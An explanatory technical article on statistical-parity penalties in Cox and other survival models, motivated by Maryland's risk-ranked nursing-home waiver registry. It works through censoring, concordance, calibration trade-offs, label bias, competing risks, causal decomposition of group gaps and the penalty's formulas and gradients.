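# Penalising group differences in predicted risk: statistical parity as a training objective and its limits in survival models

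## What the penalty is and what a survival model predicts

A group penalty is an extra term in a predictive model's loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The term grows with the difference between the model's average predictions for groups such as age bands, sexes or races, so training pulls those averages together while fitting the model to the data. The aim is statistical parity, which means that a prediction is statistically independent of a person's group. Researchers first built such terms for models that sort people into classes, such as high and low income. They later adapted them to survival models, which predict the time until an event such as a death, a loan default or an admission to a nursing home.

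The survival version grew out of the nursing-home case. Maryland's Community Options waiver pays for care at home for older adults and people with physical disabilities. It is part of Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and a "waiver" lets a state depart from some of Medicaid's federal rules. More people want a place than the programme can take, so the rest wait on a registry. Until 2019 the state invited them to apply in the order they had signed up. In the presentation *Home and Community-Based Options Waiver Registry*, Leeds (2019), the director of the state office in charge, reported that the registry held over 20,000 people and that those who had signed up in 2012 were only then receiving applications. Leeds pointed out that such a queue may keep services from the people who need them most.

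In October 2019 the state changed the rule. It now sends 80 percent of its invitations to the registrants at greatest risk of entering a nursing home and 20 percent to those who have waited longest. According to a Maryland Department of Health report to the legislature, staff at local sites give each registrant a short screening questionnaire. A Cox model (explained below) from the Hilltop Institute, a research organisation at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, turns the answers into a risk score, and the state's information system reruns the model every night. The system is still in use. The Maryland Department of Health's *Community First Choice (CFC) Program and Home and Community-based Options (Community Options)* (2025) reports 23,461 people on the registry and at least 700 invitations a month, so about 560 of those invitations are allocated by risk score. In 2024 Hilltop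 checked whether the model was finding the people at highest risk and concluded that it was. That check concerns how the model ranks people, which is separate from whether average scores differ between groups.

Admission rates very probably differ between groups, at least by age. Leeds's presentation lists increased age among the characteristics associated with a higher risk of admission, along with chronic illness, unstable housing and a lack of informal help. By the department's own counts, roughly 2 percent of registrants under 50 and 19 percent of those 85 and over had a nursing-facility stay in 2019. These percentages are base rates, meaning the proportion of each group that experiences the event within a stated period.

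Motivated by the Maryland list, Keya, Islam and colleagues proposed the first Cox models with fairness penalties in *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models* (2020). One of the team, Ian Stockwell, had led the work on Maryland's risk scores, according to the Hilltop Institute's *Risk-Based Prioritization List* (2019). The team added neural networks in a longer version, *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Survival Models* (2021). Waiting-list data are not public, so they tested the penalties on three public datasets, which covered reoffending and two kinds of patient mortality. Using the penalties in Maryland was a goal for later.

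### Time-to-event data and the Cox model

Suppose the state follows four registrants for two years. The last column holds an imaginary model's scores, which the rest of this example uses.

| Registrant | Age band | What happened | Recorded time | Admission seen? | Partial hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75 or over | Entered a nursing home | 4 months | Yes | 4 |
| Ben | 75 or over | Entered a nursing home | 10 months | Yes | 1 |
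| Carl | Under 75 | Moved out of the state | 6 months | No | 0.5 |
| Dora | Under 75 | Still at home at the end | 24 months | No | 2 |

Carl's and Dora's records are censored, which means we know only that Carl had not been admitted by month 6 and Dora had not been admitted by month 24. *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis* (Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2022) gives each person an event time Y and a censoring time C. The dataset holds only the earlier of the two, T = min(Y, C), and a marker for which one it was. Dropping the censored records would be a bad mistake, because only Ann and Ben would remain, and everyone in the dataset would enter a nursing home within ten months.

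Survival models get round this by working with the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs at time t among people who have not yet had it:

h(t) = lim (Δt → 0) P(t ≤ T < t + Δt, given T ≥ t) / Δt, where T here stands for the event time itself.

A hazard of 0.02 per month means that, of every 100 people still at home, about two will enter a nursing home in the coming month. Carl can contribute to the hazard estimate for six months and then drop out of it. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard H(t), which determines the survival probability S(t) = exp(−H(t)), the chance of not having had the event by time t. With a constant hazard of 0.02 per month, the chance of still being at home after a year is exp(−0.24), or 79 percent.

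The Cox proportional hazards model, which David Cox published in 1972 and which *Individual Fairness under Uncertainty* (2023) calls the most commonly used survival method, splits a person's hazard into two factors:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) · exp(f(x))

The baseline hazard h₀(t) changes over time and is the same for everyone. The partial hazard exp(f(x)) depends on a person's features x and stays fixed over time. The log-risk score f(x) is a weighted sum of the features in the classic model, and a neural network computes it in later versions. If Ann's partial hazard is 4, her hazard is four times the baseline at every moment.

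A person's survival probability is the baseline survival probability raised to the power of their partial hazard: S(t|x) = S₀(t)^exp(f(x)). If S₀ at 24 months is 0.90, Ben's chance of admission within two years is 10 percent, Dora's is 1 − 0.90², or 19 percent, and Ann's is 34 percent. Ann's hazard is four times Ben's, but her probability of admission is a bit less than four times his, and the shortfall grows as the risks rise.

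The usual survival objective for this model is the negative logarithm of the Cox partial likelihood:

L(f) = −Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ) − log Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ)) ]

The outer sum runs over people with an observed event, and the inner sum runs over everyone still under observation and event-free just before that event. For each admission, the formula computes the admitted person's share of the total partial hazard. When Ann goes in at month 4, all four are at risk and her share is 4/7.5, or 0.53. When Ben goes in at month 10, Carl has left and Ann has already been admitted, so Ben's share is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. The loss is −log 0.53 − log 0.33, about 1.73. A model that gave Ben a higher score than Dora would have a lower loss. The baseline hazard appears in the numerator and denominator of every share and cancels, so it can be left out of training and estimated afterwards.

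### Ranking, error and calibration

The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs that the model puts in the right order. A pair is comparable if we know which person was admitted first. Ann was admitted first, so she forms a comparable pair with each of the others, and Ben forms one with Dora. Carl and Ben are not comparable, because Carl may have entered a nursing home in another state before month 10. Ann has the highest score, so her three pairs are in the right order. Ben and Dora are in the wrong order, because Ben has the lower score although he was admitted and she was not. The model orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its concordance index is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

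The Brier score measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, here the probability of still being at home at month 12. Suppose the baseline survival probability at that month is 0.95. The model gives Dora a 90 percent chance, and she was at home, so her squared error is (1 − 0.90)², or 0.01. It gives Ben 95 percent, but he had already gone in, so his squared error is about 0.90. Carl's status at month 12 is unknown. The usual correction leaves him out and gives more weight to people whose status is known. If a quarter of registrants would have dropped out of observation by month 12, each person still under observation then counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33 people. The score is the weighted average of the squared errors, and lower is better.

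Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and what then happens. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 registrants a 20 percent chance of admission within two years, about 20 of them should be admitted in that time. One of the calibration measures that Sonabend and colleagues examine compares the number of events a model predicts in a test set with the number that occur.

A model can rank people well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every admission probability leaves the order unchanged, and therefore the concordance index too, but the model then predicts half as many admissions. A waiting list uses only the order, which is why Keya and colleagues call the concordance index "highly relevant for waitlists". A health department needs calibrated probabilities to estimate how many beds or how much money it will require.

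### Statistical parity and the penalised objective

Let R be a model's prediction and A the sensitive attribute, the characteristic across which someone wants to compare predictions. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds if R and A are independent:

P(R ≤ r, given A = a) = P(R ≤ r) for every value r and every group a.

In words, the whole distribution of predictions is the same in each group. On a waiting list, people over 75 would make up the same share of the top tenth as of the whole list, and the same would be true at every other cut-off.

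The definition does not include the event itself. *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* (2022) makes this point about the measures of Keya and colleagues, which use the model's outputs but not the observed times or event markers. Because the penalty involves no outcomes, censoring cannot distort it. But the penalty is also the same whether a gap of a given size reflects a real difference in base rates or comes from a faulty model. If base rates differ, a model that is calibrated in every group must have different average predictions across groups.

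A survival model predicts a curve over time for each person, but R has to be a single number, so the modeller must also choose which number to use. It could be the log-risk score, the partial hazard, or the survival probability at a chosen date. In the four-person example, the older pair have an average partial hazard of 2.5 and the younger pair 1.25, a gap of 1.25. The gap is 0.69 on the log-risk scale and 10 percentage points in the probability of admission within two years. A penalty on one of these gaps acts differently from a penalty on another.

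Matching entire distributions during training is awkward, so the group penalty settles for the averages:

minimise L(f) + λ · | average prediction in group a − average prediction in group b |

L(f) is the survival objective, and the penalty weight λ sets how much the gap counts against fit. With more than two groups, the penalty can be the largest deviation of any group's average from the population average; Keya and colleagues do this with partial hazards. Independence implies equal averages, but not the reverse. Two groups can have the same average even if one has only scores close to that average and the other mixes very high scores with very low ones, and the second group will then fill the top of the list.

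The penalty is a soft constraint, so training may leave a gap open if closing it would worsen the fit too much. Let g be the gap and g₀ its value in the model that fits best without the penalty. Close to that model, a smooth loss rises by roughly (k/2)(g − g₀)², where k measures how quickly the fit worsens as the gap moves away from g₀. For positive g₀, adding the penalty λ|g| and minimising gives g = g₀ − λ/k when λ is smaller than k·g₀, and zero otherwise. With g₀ = 0.30 and k = 10, a weight of 1 leaves a gap of 0.20, a weight of 2 leaves 0.10, and a weight of 3 closes it. Some developers penalise the squared gap instead, which gives g = k·g₀/(k + 2λ). This shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. With either penalty, the same λ can nearly eliminate the gap in one dataset and barely reduce it in another, because k and g₀ depend on the data.

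For each dataset in their 2021 experiments, Keya and colleagues used a development sample to choose the λ with the smallest gap among those that lowered the concordance index by no more than 5 percent. They then measured the largest deviation of a group's average partial hazard from the population average on held-out people. For the linear Cox model, this deviation fell from 0.42 to 0.08 between racial groups in the reoffending data, while the concordance index fell from 0.665 to 0.658. Between people up to 65 and people over 65, the deviation fell from 3.00 to 0.29 in a study of a blood protein and mortality, and from 0.28 to 0.06 among seriously ill hospital patients. The concordance index fell from 0.803 to 0.777 in the first of these and from 0.738 to 0.708 in the second. The gaps shrank by roughly 80 to 90 percent with a modest loss in ranking accuracy, but none of them closed. The size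 of the remaining gaps depends partly on the team's choice of a 5 percent limit.

The developer needs the sensitive attribute for the training data to compute group averages, and incomplete or coarse records can make this difficult. On Maryland's registry in September 2020, sex was missing for 4 percent of people and age for 8 percent, and a fifth were in a racial category of "other" that combined several groups with the unknowns. Once f is trained, scoring a new person requires only the features in x, so the attribute isn't needed if the developer left it out of x. The penalty still affects that person's score, because during training it reduced the weight on other features that differ between groups.

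### Origins in classification and regression

Early work on this subject began from the failure of the obvious remedy, which is to leave the attribute out and do nothing else. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, repeat the standard example from US census records. About 30 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women had a high income, a difference of 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats features as independent of one another within each class, widened the difference to about 0.34 in its predictions. Retraining it without gender reduced the difference only to 0.28, undoing less than half of the increase, because other features still carried much of the same information.

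The example comes from Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer's *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010). They wanted classifications "restricted to be independent with respect to a given sensitive attribute", according to the abstract reprinted in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020). They were considering data whose labels came from biased decisions, where a model that reproduces the labels also reproduces the bias. In the most successful of their three methods, the model lets every feature depend on both class and gender, and the algorithm then changes the joint frequencies of class and gender until the difference in predicted rates is close to zero. This method corrects a fitted model and adds no penalty to the loss.

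Kamishima and colleagues moved the correction into training. They added a term to the loss of a logistic regression, with its own weight, η, which corresponds to λ here. (Their λ is the weight of an ordinary penalty against overfitting.) The term estimates the mutual information between the predicted class and the sensitive attribute, a measure of dependence that is zero only if the two are independent. But the estimate uses the average predicted probability in each group, so it is zero whenever those averages are equal, even if the probabilities are spread differently around them. Their model also has separate coefficients for each group, so unlike the penalised Cox model, it needs the attribute for prediction as well as training.

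A year later, Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) took this step for predictions on a continuous scale. They studied linear regression under constraints on a sensitive attribute's effect, one of which forces the mean prediction to be equal across groups. If w is the vector of coefficients and d is the difference between the two groups' average features, the gap in mean predictions is d·w, so the constraint is the single linear equation d·w = 0. Least squares under this constraint has an exact solution, which is the ordinary coefficients ŵ minus (XᵀX)⁻¹d · (d·ŵ) / (dᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹d), where X is the table of features. There is no penalty weight to choose, and the gap on the training data is exactly zero, however much accuracy is lost.

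A Cox model has no such formula, because its partial hazard is an exponential and its loss has no closed-form minimum. Keya and colleagues (2020) therefore returned to the weighted sum that Kamishima and colleagues had used. They replaced the logistic loss with the partial likelihood, used a difference of average partial hazards as the penalty, and minimised the sum by gradient descent.

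## Deciding whether equal average predictions are the right aim

A group penalty is worth using only if the gap it shrinks should not exist. We cannot determine that from the survival objective. The answer depends on how well the records capture the event and on what happens to people who get high scores.

### The conflict with calibration

Let R now be the predicted probability of the event within a stated period, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A is again the person's group. Calibration within groups means that, among members of a group who get the prediction r, a share r has the event:

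P(Y = 1, given R = r and A = a) = r

Now average both sides over all the predictions in group a. The left side becomes the group's base rate and the right side becomes its average prediction:

P(Y = 1, given A = a) = average of R in group a

The gap between two groups' average predictions therefore equals the gap between their base rates, so it is zero only when the base rates are equal. In a survival model, the predicted risk R is 1 − S(t|x) at a chosen date t, and a group's base rate is the proportion of its members who have the event by t.

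If two groups of 1,000 people have event rates of 10 and 20 percent, a calibrated model predicts 100 events in the first group and 200 in the second. A model that predicts an average risk of 15 percent for both groups predicts 150 events in each, overstating the first group's risk by 5 percentage points and understating the second's by 5. Its total of 300 predicted events still matches the number that occur, so comparing totals for the whole population would not reveal these errors.

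Group size also affects how far a shared average is from each group's event rate. If the first group has 9,000 members and the second 1,000, the overall event rate is 11 percent. A shared average of 11 percent is 1 point too high for the large group and 9 points too low for the small one.

A penalty that narrows the gap in average predictions without closing it causes a smaller error of the same kind. If the base rates differ by d and the penalised averages by g, the two groups' calibration errors differ by d − g. For example, if the base rates differ by 10 points and the penalised averages by 4, the calibration errors differ by 6 points.

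All of this takes the recorded Y as the truth, which it may not be.

### When the records are wrong

Many US health systems use a commercial algorithm to find patients who need extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and less was spent on Black patients because access to care was unequal. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

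*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term label bias for systematic error in measuring the outcome. Spending is a biased label for medical need, and arrest is a biased label for crime. Parity is an attractive remedy because the penalty does not use the faulty outcomes. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the label untrustworthy.

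But parity is the right correction only if the true rates are equal. Suppose the recorded rates are 10 and 20 percent, and the records miss some events in the first group only:

- If they miss half of that group's events, its true rate is 20 percent. Equal averages are then right, although a shared average of 15 percent is too low for everyone.
- If they miss a fifth, its true rate is 12.5 percent, and equal averages overcorrect.
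- If they miss two-thirds, its true rate is 30 percent. It should have the higher average by 10 points, and parity makes only half of the correction.

A developer who can estimate how many events the records miss should aim for the corrected difference between groups, which may not be zero. Finding a better outcome to predict is better still. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with Obermeyer's team on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure, without equalising average scores.

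There may be no better record of undetected crime, but leaving out a feature can help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime. Their rule is to drop a feature if, given the other features, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs. The correlation with the true outcome usually has to be assumed, because nobody observes that outcome. A group penalty is less selective, because it acts on features that differ between groups whether the difference comes from policing or from behaviour.

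Survival data can also create a false gap when one event prevents another, as death prevents entry to a nursing home. Analysts often treat the competing event, here death, as censoring, and the model then estimates how many people would enter a home if nobody died first. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, proved that this overstates risk. They showed that the error at time t, as a proportion of the model's estimate, is the probability that the competing event comes first among people who would otherwise have had the event of interest by t. The model therefore overstates risk more for groups with more competing events, however flexible it is.

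Suppose older people have a monthly hazard of 0.0125 for entering a nursing home and 0.020 for death, while younger people have hazards of 0.010 and 0.001. If the hazards are constant and independent, 21 percent of each group enter a home within two years. A model that treats deaths as censoring predicts 26 percent for the older group and 21 percent for the younger. This gap is entirely due to treating deaths as censoring, and modelling death as a separate event removes it. A penalty on group differences could also close the gap, but might do so partly by raising the younger group's prediction, which was already correct.

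### When the difference is real

Keya and colleagues tested their penalty on the blood-protein study, in which 28 percent of 7,874 people died during follow-up, and used age as the sensitive attribute. Older people die sooner, and this difference is unlikely to come from recording errors because death is hard to misrecord. The penalty removed most of the gap in predicted risk between the age groups, so the penalised model very probably predicts too few deaths among older people and too many among younger people, even though it ranks people almost as well as before.

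In *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu and Chen (2024) use age to argue against any measure that ignores outcomes, as they had in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*. Because age often predicts health outcomes well, they prefer a model that is equally accurate for each age group to one that gives the groups similar predictions. Concordance imparity measures the accuracy gap as the largest difference between groups in how accurately the model ranks their members.

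The objection is decisive for mortality by age but much weaker for outcomes like medical spending, because errors in the recorded outcomes carry over into any measure of accuracy. A model could rank Black and White patients equally well by cost and still lead to too little help for Black patients. The parity penalty ignores the outcomes, which is a partial advantage in such cases. However, the survival term in the loss still fits the model to the biased record, so the ranking within each group can remain wrong after the group averages converge.

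A real difference between groups can also be unjust. Keya and colleagues argue for correcting predictions because unfair social processes affect people's lives and, through them, the data. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate two problems that this argument combines. Records may describe people wrongly (measurement bias), or they may correctly describe people whose circumstances have held them back (life's bias). They use two counterexamples to reject the rule that parity is right exactly when groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias then separates them.

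In one example, discrimination keeps the mothers in one group poor, so more of them live near polluting factories and more of their children have a severe congenital disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines. A perfect predictor would select more pregnancies from the poorer group for treatment. Nobody has reason to object, because everyone who needs the treatment gets it and everyone else avoids the migraines. Equal selection rates would mean withholding the treatment from someone who needs it or giving it to someone who does not.

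The example applies to waiting lists, where a high score brings help. If bad housing raises one group's risk of entering a nursing home, a parity penalty in training lowers that group's scores relative to other groups' and moves help away from the people harmed by the housing. In sentencing, a high score brings a harsher sentence, so equalising scores would benefit the higher-risk group. Even there, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found parity "a difficult criterion to motivate" and left it out of the analysis, but thought it better suited to hiring or admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions.

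### Spreading a scarce benefit

The other counterexample supports parity even where no injustice has occurred. After a flood, rescue drones save more people per flight in a dense city than in its suburbs. A model that maximises rescues therefore sends most drones to the city, and the group that lives mainly there is perhaps ten times more likely to survive. Nobody did anything wrong by living in the suburbs, and everyone needs rescue equally. Hertweck and colleagues recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved. A moderate penalty weight produces such a compromise.

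Giving two groups equal numbers of places can mean reaching fewer people who would have had the event, but how many fewer depends on how scarce the places are. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and a quarter of the first and half of the second have a 40 percent risk of the event, while everyone else has almost none. The base rates are again 10 and 20 percent. If a programme has 300 places and selects people by risk, with ties broken by lot, about 100 places go to the first group and 200 to the second. Giving each group 150 places still fills every place with a high-risk person. Either way, the programme reaches about 120 people who would have had the event.

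With 600 places, equal shares are less efficient than ranking by risk. The first group has only 250 high-risk members for its 300 places, so 50 places go to people at almost no risk. The programme reaches 220 people who would have had the event, instead of 240.

Dividing the 300 places equally between the two groups makes some high-risk people worse off. Under ranking by risk, every high-risk person has a 40 percent chance of a place. With equal shares, that chance rises to 60 percent in the first group and falls to 30 percent in the second, even though high-risk people in both groups have the same risk.

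### Equal shares with the wrong people

A programme can satisfy parity without choosing the high-risk members of each group. If it gave the first group's 150 places to low-risk people, the shares would still be equal, but the programme would reach 60 future events instead of 120. This is the main weakness of statistical parity identified in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which describes three forms of it.

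A decision-maker may choose unqualified members of a group on purpose, so that their poor results seem to justify future discrimination. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They mention a milder version in hiring, where some firms interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to choose the best ones.

People can also make the wrong choice out of ignorance. Suppose the most talented students in one group go into engineering and the most talented in another go into finance. An employer who looks for finance graduates in both groups can hire equal proportions of each and still miss the best people in the first group.

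A third problem is that two groups can have equal averages while subsets of them are treated differently. An advertiser can show an offer to equal shares of two groups but choose people who are likely to want it in one group and people who are unlikely to want it in the other. Similarly, equal average scores for men and women don't imply equal averages for older men and older women.

A penalised survival model is less exposed to deliberate selection of the wrong people, because the survival objective still rewards correct ranking, but it can select the wrong people as a side effect. Suppose frailty predicts nursing-home admission equally well in every group but is more common in one. Reducing the coefficient on frailty narrows the gap in predicted risk between groups, but also makes the model worse at identifying the frail people within each group.

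Dwork and colleagues start instead from the principle that a decision rule should treat similar people similarly. If d(x, y) measures how different two people x and y are for the task, the rule's probabilities of each outcome for them may differ by at most d(x, y). This rules out arbitrary choices within a group, but somebody has to supply d, and Dwork and colleagues regard justifying it as one of the hardest parts of their proposal.

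When the groups are very different, treating similar people similarly does not produce parity. For organisations that want parity anyway, Dwork and colleagues keep the similar-treatment requirement within each group but relax it between groups. In one version, the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) reaches a related conclusion, that the most useful rule satisfying parity treats people alike if they hold similar positions within their own groups. A developer who penalises a gap between groups should therefore make sure that the model still ranks people well within each group.

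### Error rates and the impossibility results

Another possible aim is error-rate parity, which means that a model's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are the same in every group. If the model flags everyone above some cut-off as high-risk, the FPR is the share of people without the event whom it flags, and the FNR is the share of people with the event whom it misses.

This criterion was at the centre of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants scored as high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups, a property called predictive parity.

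Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. Let p be a group's base rate, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who have the event. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive value (PPV) were 60 percent and the false negative rate 30 percent in both groups, the false positive rate would be 49 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for White defendants. When base rates differ and the PPV is the same in both groups, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups unless the PPV is 100 percent, which means nobody is wrongly flagged.

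Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without a cut-off. They consider three conditions on predicted probabilities:

- The predictions are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the event get the same average prediction in each group.
- People who do not have the event get the same average prediction in each group.

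Predictions can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features determine every outcome with certainty. Similarly, predictions can nearly meet all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judgement as much as to algorithms.

Neither theorem is about statistical parity, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe as "often neither feasible nor desirable" in risk assessment. But parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. A model flags a share p · (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) · FPR of a group with base rate p. If two groups have the same error rates, their flagged shares differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). With base rates of 10 and 20 percent, an FNR of 30 percent and an FPR of 10 percent, the model flags 16 percent of one group and 22 percent of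 the other. The shares would be equal only if 1 − FNR equalled FPR, in which case the model would be no better than guessing.

| Aim | What is equal across groups | Uses outcomes? | Result with event rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The distribution of predictions | No | At least one group's average risk is wrong |
| Calibration within groups | The event rate among people with the same predicted probability | Yes | Average predictions are 10% and 20% |
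| Error-rate parity | False positive and false negative rates | Yes | A useful model flags more of the 20% group |
| Zero concordance imparity | Accuracy of ranking | Yes | No particular gap in averages follows |

### Where a gap comes from

Two gaps of the same size can have different causes. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) splits the difference between two groups' survival curves at each time t into three parts. The indirect part comes through things that group membership may affect, such as how ill people are when they reach hospital. The spurious part comes from characteristics that differ between groups without membership causing them, such as age, and the direct part is the remaining difference.

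The calculation starts from an average in which three group labels can vary separately:

average survival = Σ S(t | a₁, z, w) · P(w | a₂, z) · P(z | a₃)

z stands for characteristics like age, w for characteristics like severity of illness, and the sum runs over all their combinations. The formula gives the minority group's survival when all three labels are set to that group. Switching a₁ to the majority group changes the result by the direct part of the difference, then switching a₂ as well changes it by the indirect part, and finally switching a₃ changes it by the spurious part.

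Plečko applied this to 249,958 intensive-care patients in Australia, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. Non-Indigenous patients had a survival advantage that grew for about three weeks after admission and then shrank. After 80 days the total difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the parts that made it up were far from zero. Indigenous patients were more seriously ill on arrival, and by day 50 this had lowered their survival by almost 3 percentage points, in a population where fewer than 10 percent died. This effect kept growing until day 180. Their lower average age and the direct part both raised their survival.

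Average predicted survival at 180 days barely differs between the groups here, so a penalty on that difference would have had almost no effect. In other data, the penalty might remove a gap that comes entirely from age. It depends only on the total gap, so a developer who objects to one source of the gap cannot use it to correct that source alone.

The split depends on having measured the common causes of group membership, illness and survival. Plečko notes that the Australian data may omit genetic variation and remoteness. The direct part also includes every pathway that the measured characteristics miss, so it is not by itself evidence that hospitals treated anyone differently.

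### Questions to answer before training

1. **Is the recorded event the one that matters?** *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. If it is a poor proxy, look for a better one before adding a penalty, and estimate how many events the records miss in each group.
2. **Do competing events remove more people from one group?** If so, model those events first and then measure the gap again.
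3. **What does a high score bring?** If it brings help, find out which group would lose places under the penalty, and whether its members need them more.
4. **Which sources of the gap are objectionable?** Age may be a legitimate reason for a difference in predicted mortality, while poor access to care may call for action outside the model.
5. **Will anyone use the probabilities themselves?** If so, a calibration error of several points in one group matters even when the ranking is good.
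6. **Does a rule require equal shares?** Under a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, a hiring rate below four-fifths of another group's can point to unlawful discrimination. That rule concerns who gets selected, and equal average scores do not guarantee equal selection.

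## Writing the penalty for a Cox model

Keya and colleagues apply their group penalty to the partial hazard. In the linear model this is exp(βᵀx), where x lists a person's features, β lists the coefficients and βᵀx is the log-risk score. Let m(a) be the average partial hazard in group a, and m the average over everyone. The group penalty is the deviation of whichever group is furthest from the population average:

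F = maxₐ | m(a) − m |

The training objective adds it to the negative log partial likelihood:

minimise −Σᵢ [ βᵀxᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(βᵀxⱼ) ] + λ · F

The sums run over the same people as before.

With two groups, F is a fixed fraction of the gap between their averages. If one group makes up a share p of the population, its average differs from m by (1 − p) times the gap, and the other group's by p times the gap. The smaller group therefore has the larger deviation. A gap of 1 gives a penalty of 0.5 if the groups are equal in size and 0.9 if one group has 90 percent of the population, so the same penalty in two datasets can correspond to quite different gaps.

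*A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) penalises the same measure, the largest deviation of a group's average from the population average, but computes it from survival probabilities and averages it over time.

### Signs and scale

The signs in the 2021 paper's objective, −(L + λF), need checking before the formula is reused, because the paper defines L in two ways. One equation defines L as the negative log partial likelihood, so training would have to maximise the objective. The text just below calls L the log-likelihood, and then neither direction works, because minimising the objective would fit the data but reward a larger difference between groups, while maximising it would shrink the difference but ruin the fit. In their 2020 version, Keya and colleagues minimise −L + λF with L as the log-likelihood, which agrees with the objective above.

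The choice of λ also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged. The formula above sums the loss over events, whereas Hu and Chen divide the total by the number of people. Dividing the loss by 5,000 without changing the penalty has the same effect as multiplying λ by 5,000. In 2020 Keya and colleagues chose a λ of 1 for the reoffending data and 0.7 for the blood-protein data, very probably with an averaged loss. The log partial likelihoods they report are around −6 or −7, which can only be averages per event, because a sum over several hundred events would run into the thousands. If the training loss were summed over about 1,800 events, a λ of 1 would hardly change the group averages.

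### Intersecting groups and similar individuals

A second penalty covers subgroups defined by several attributes at once, such as women over 65. It is the largest difference between the logarithms of any two subgroups' average partial hazards:

F = max over subgroups s and s′ of | log m(s) − log m(s′) |

A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a value of 0.69 means that one subgroup's average is twice another's.

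Keya and colleagues point out that a limit on this penalty for subgroups also holds for the broader groups that contain them. The average for all women lies between the averages for older and younger women, and likewise for men. So if no subgroup's average is more than 1.5 times another's, the average for one sex cannot be more than 1.5 times the average for the other.

The group penalty can be zero for both sex and age even when the log-ratio penalty is not. Suppose older men and younger women each have an average partial hazard of 2, younger men and older women each have an average of 1, and all four subgroups are the same size. Both sexes and both age bands then average 1.5, so both group penalties are zero, but the log-ratio penalty is 0.69.

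Keya and colleagues also define an individual penalty. For each pair of people, they calculate the amount by which the difference in partial hazards exceeds a scaled distance between the two people's features, then add up these amounts over all pairs. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) develops a related penalty for log-risk scores.

### A four-person example

Groups A and B have two members each. The last column gives the person's share of the total partial hazard among those still at risk when the event occurs.

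| Person | Partial hazard | Time | Event seen? | Share at the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.0 | 1 | Yes | 2.0/4.0 = 0.50 |
| B1 | 0.8 | 2 | Yes | 0.8/2.0 = 0.40 |
| A2 | 1.0 | 3 | Yes | 1.0/1.2 = 0.83 |
| B2 | 0.2 | 4 | No | none |

The negative log partial likelihood is −log(0.50 × 0.40 × 0.83), or 1.792. The average partial hazard is 1.5 in group A, 0.5 in group B and 1.0 in the population. Both groups differ from the population average by 0.5, so the group penalty is 0.5. The log-ratio penalty is log(1.5/0.5), or 1.099. With λ = 1, the objective is 2.292 under the group penalty and 2.890 under the log-ratio penalty.

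### Gradients through the maximum and the absolute value

Gradient descent computes the slope of the objective with respect to each coefficient, then moves the coefficients slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. The maximum and the absolute value both have corners, where the slope jumps from one value to another, but the calculation is straightforward everywhere else.

Let a be the group that is furthest from the population average, and let s be +1 if its average is above m and −1 if it is below. Then the slope of the penalty with respect to β is

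s · [ average of exp(βᵀx)·x over group a − average of exp(βᵀx)·x over everyone ]

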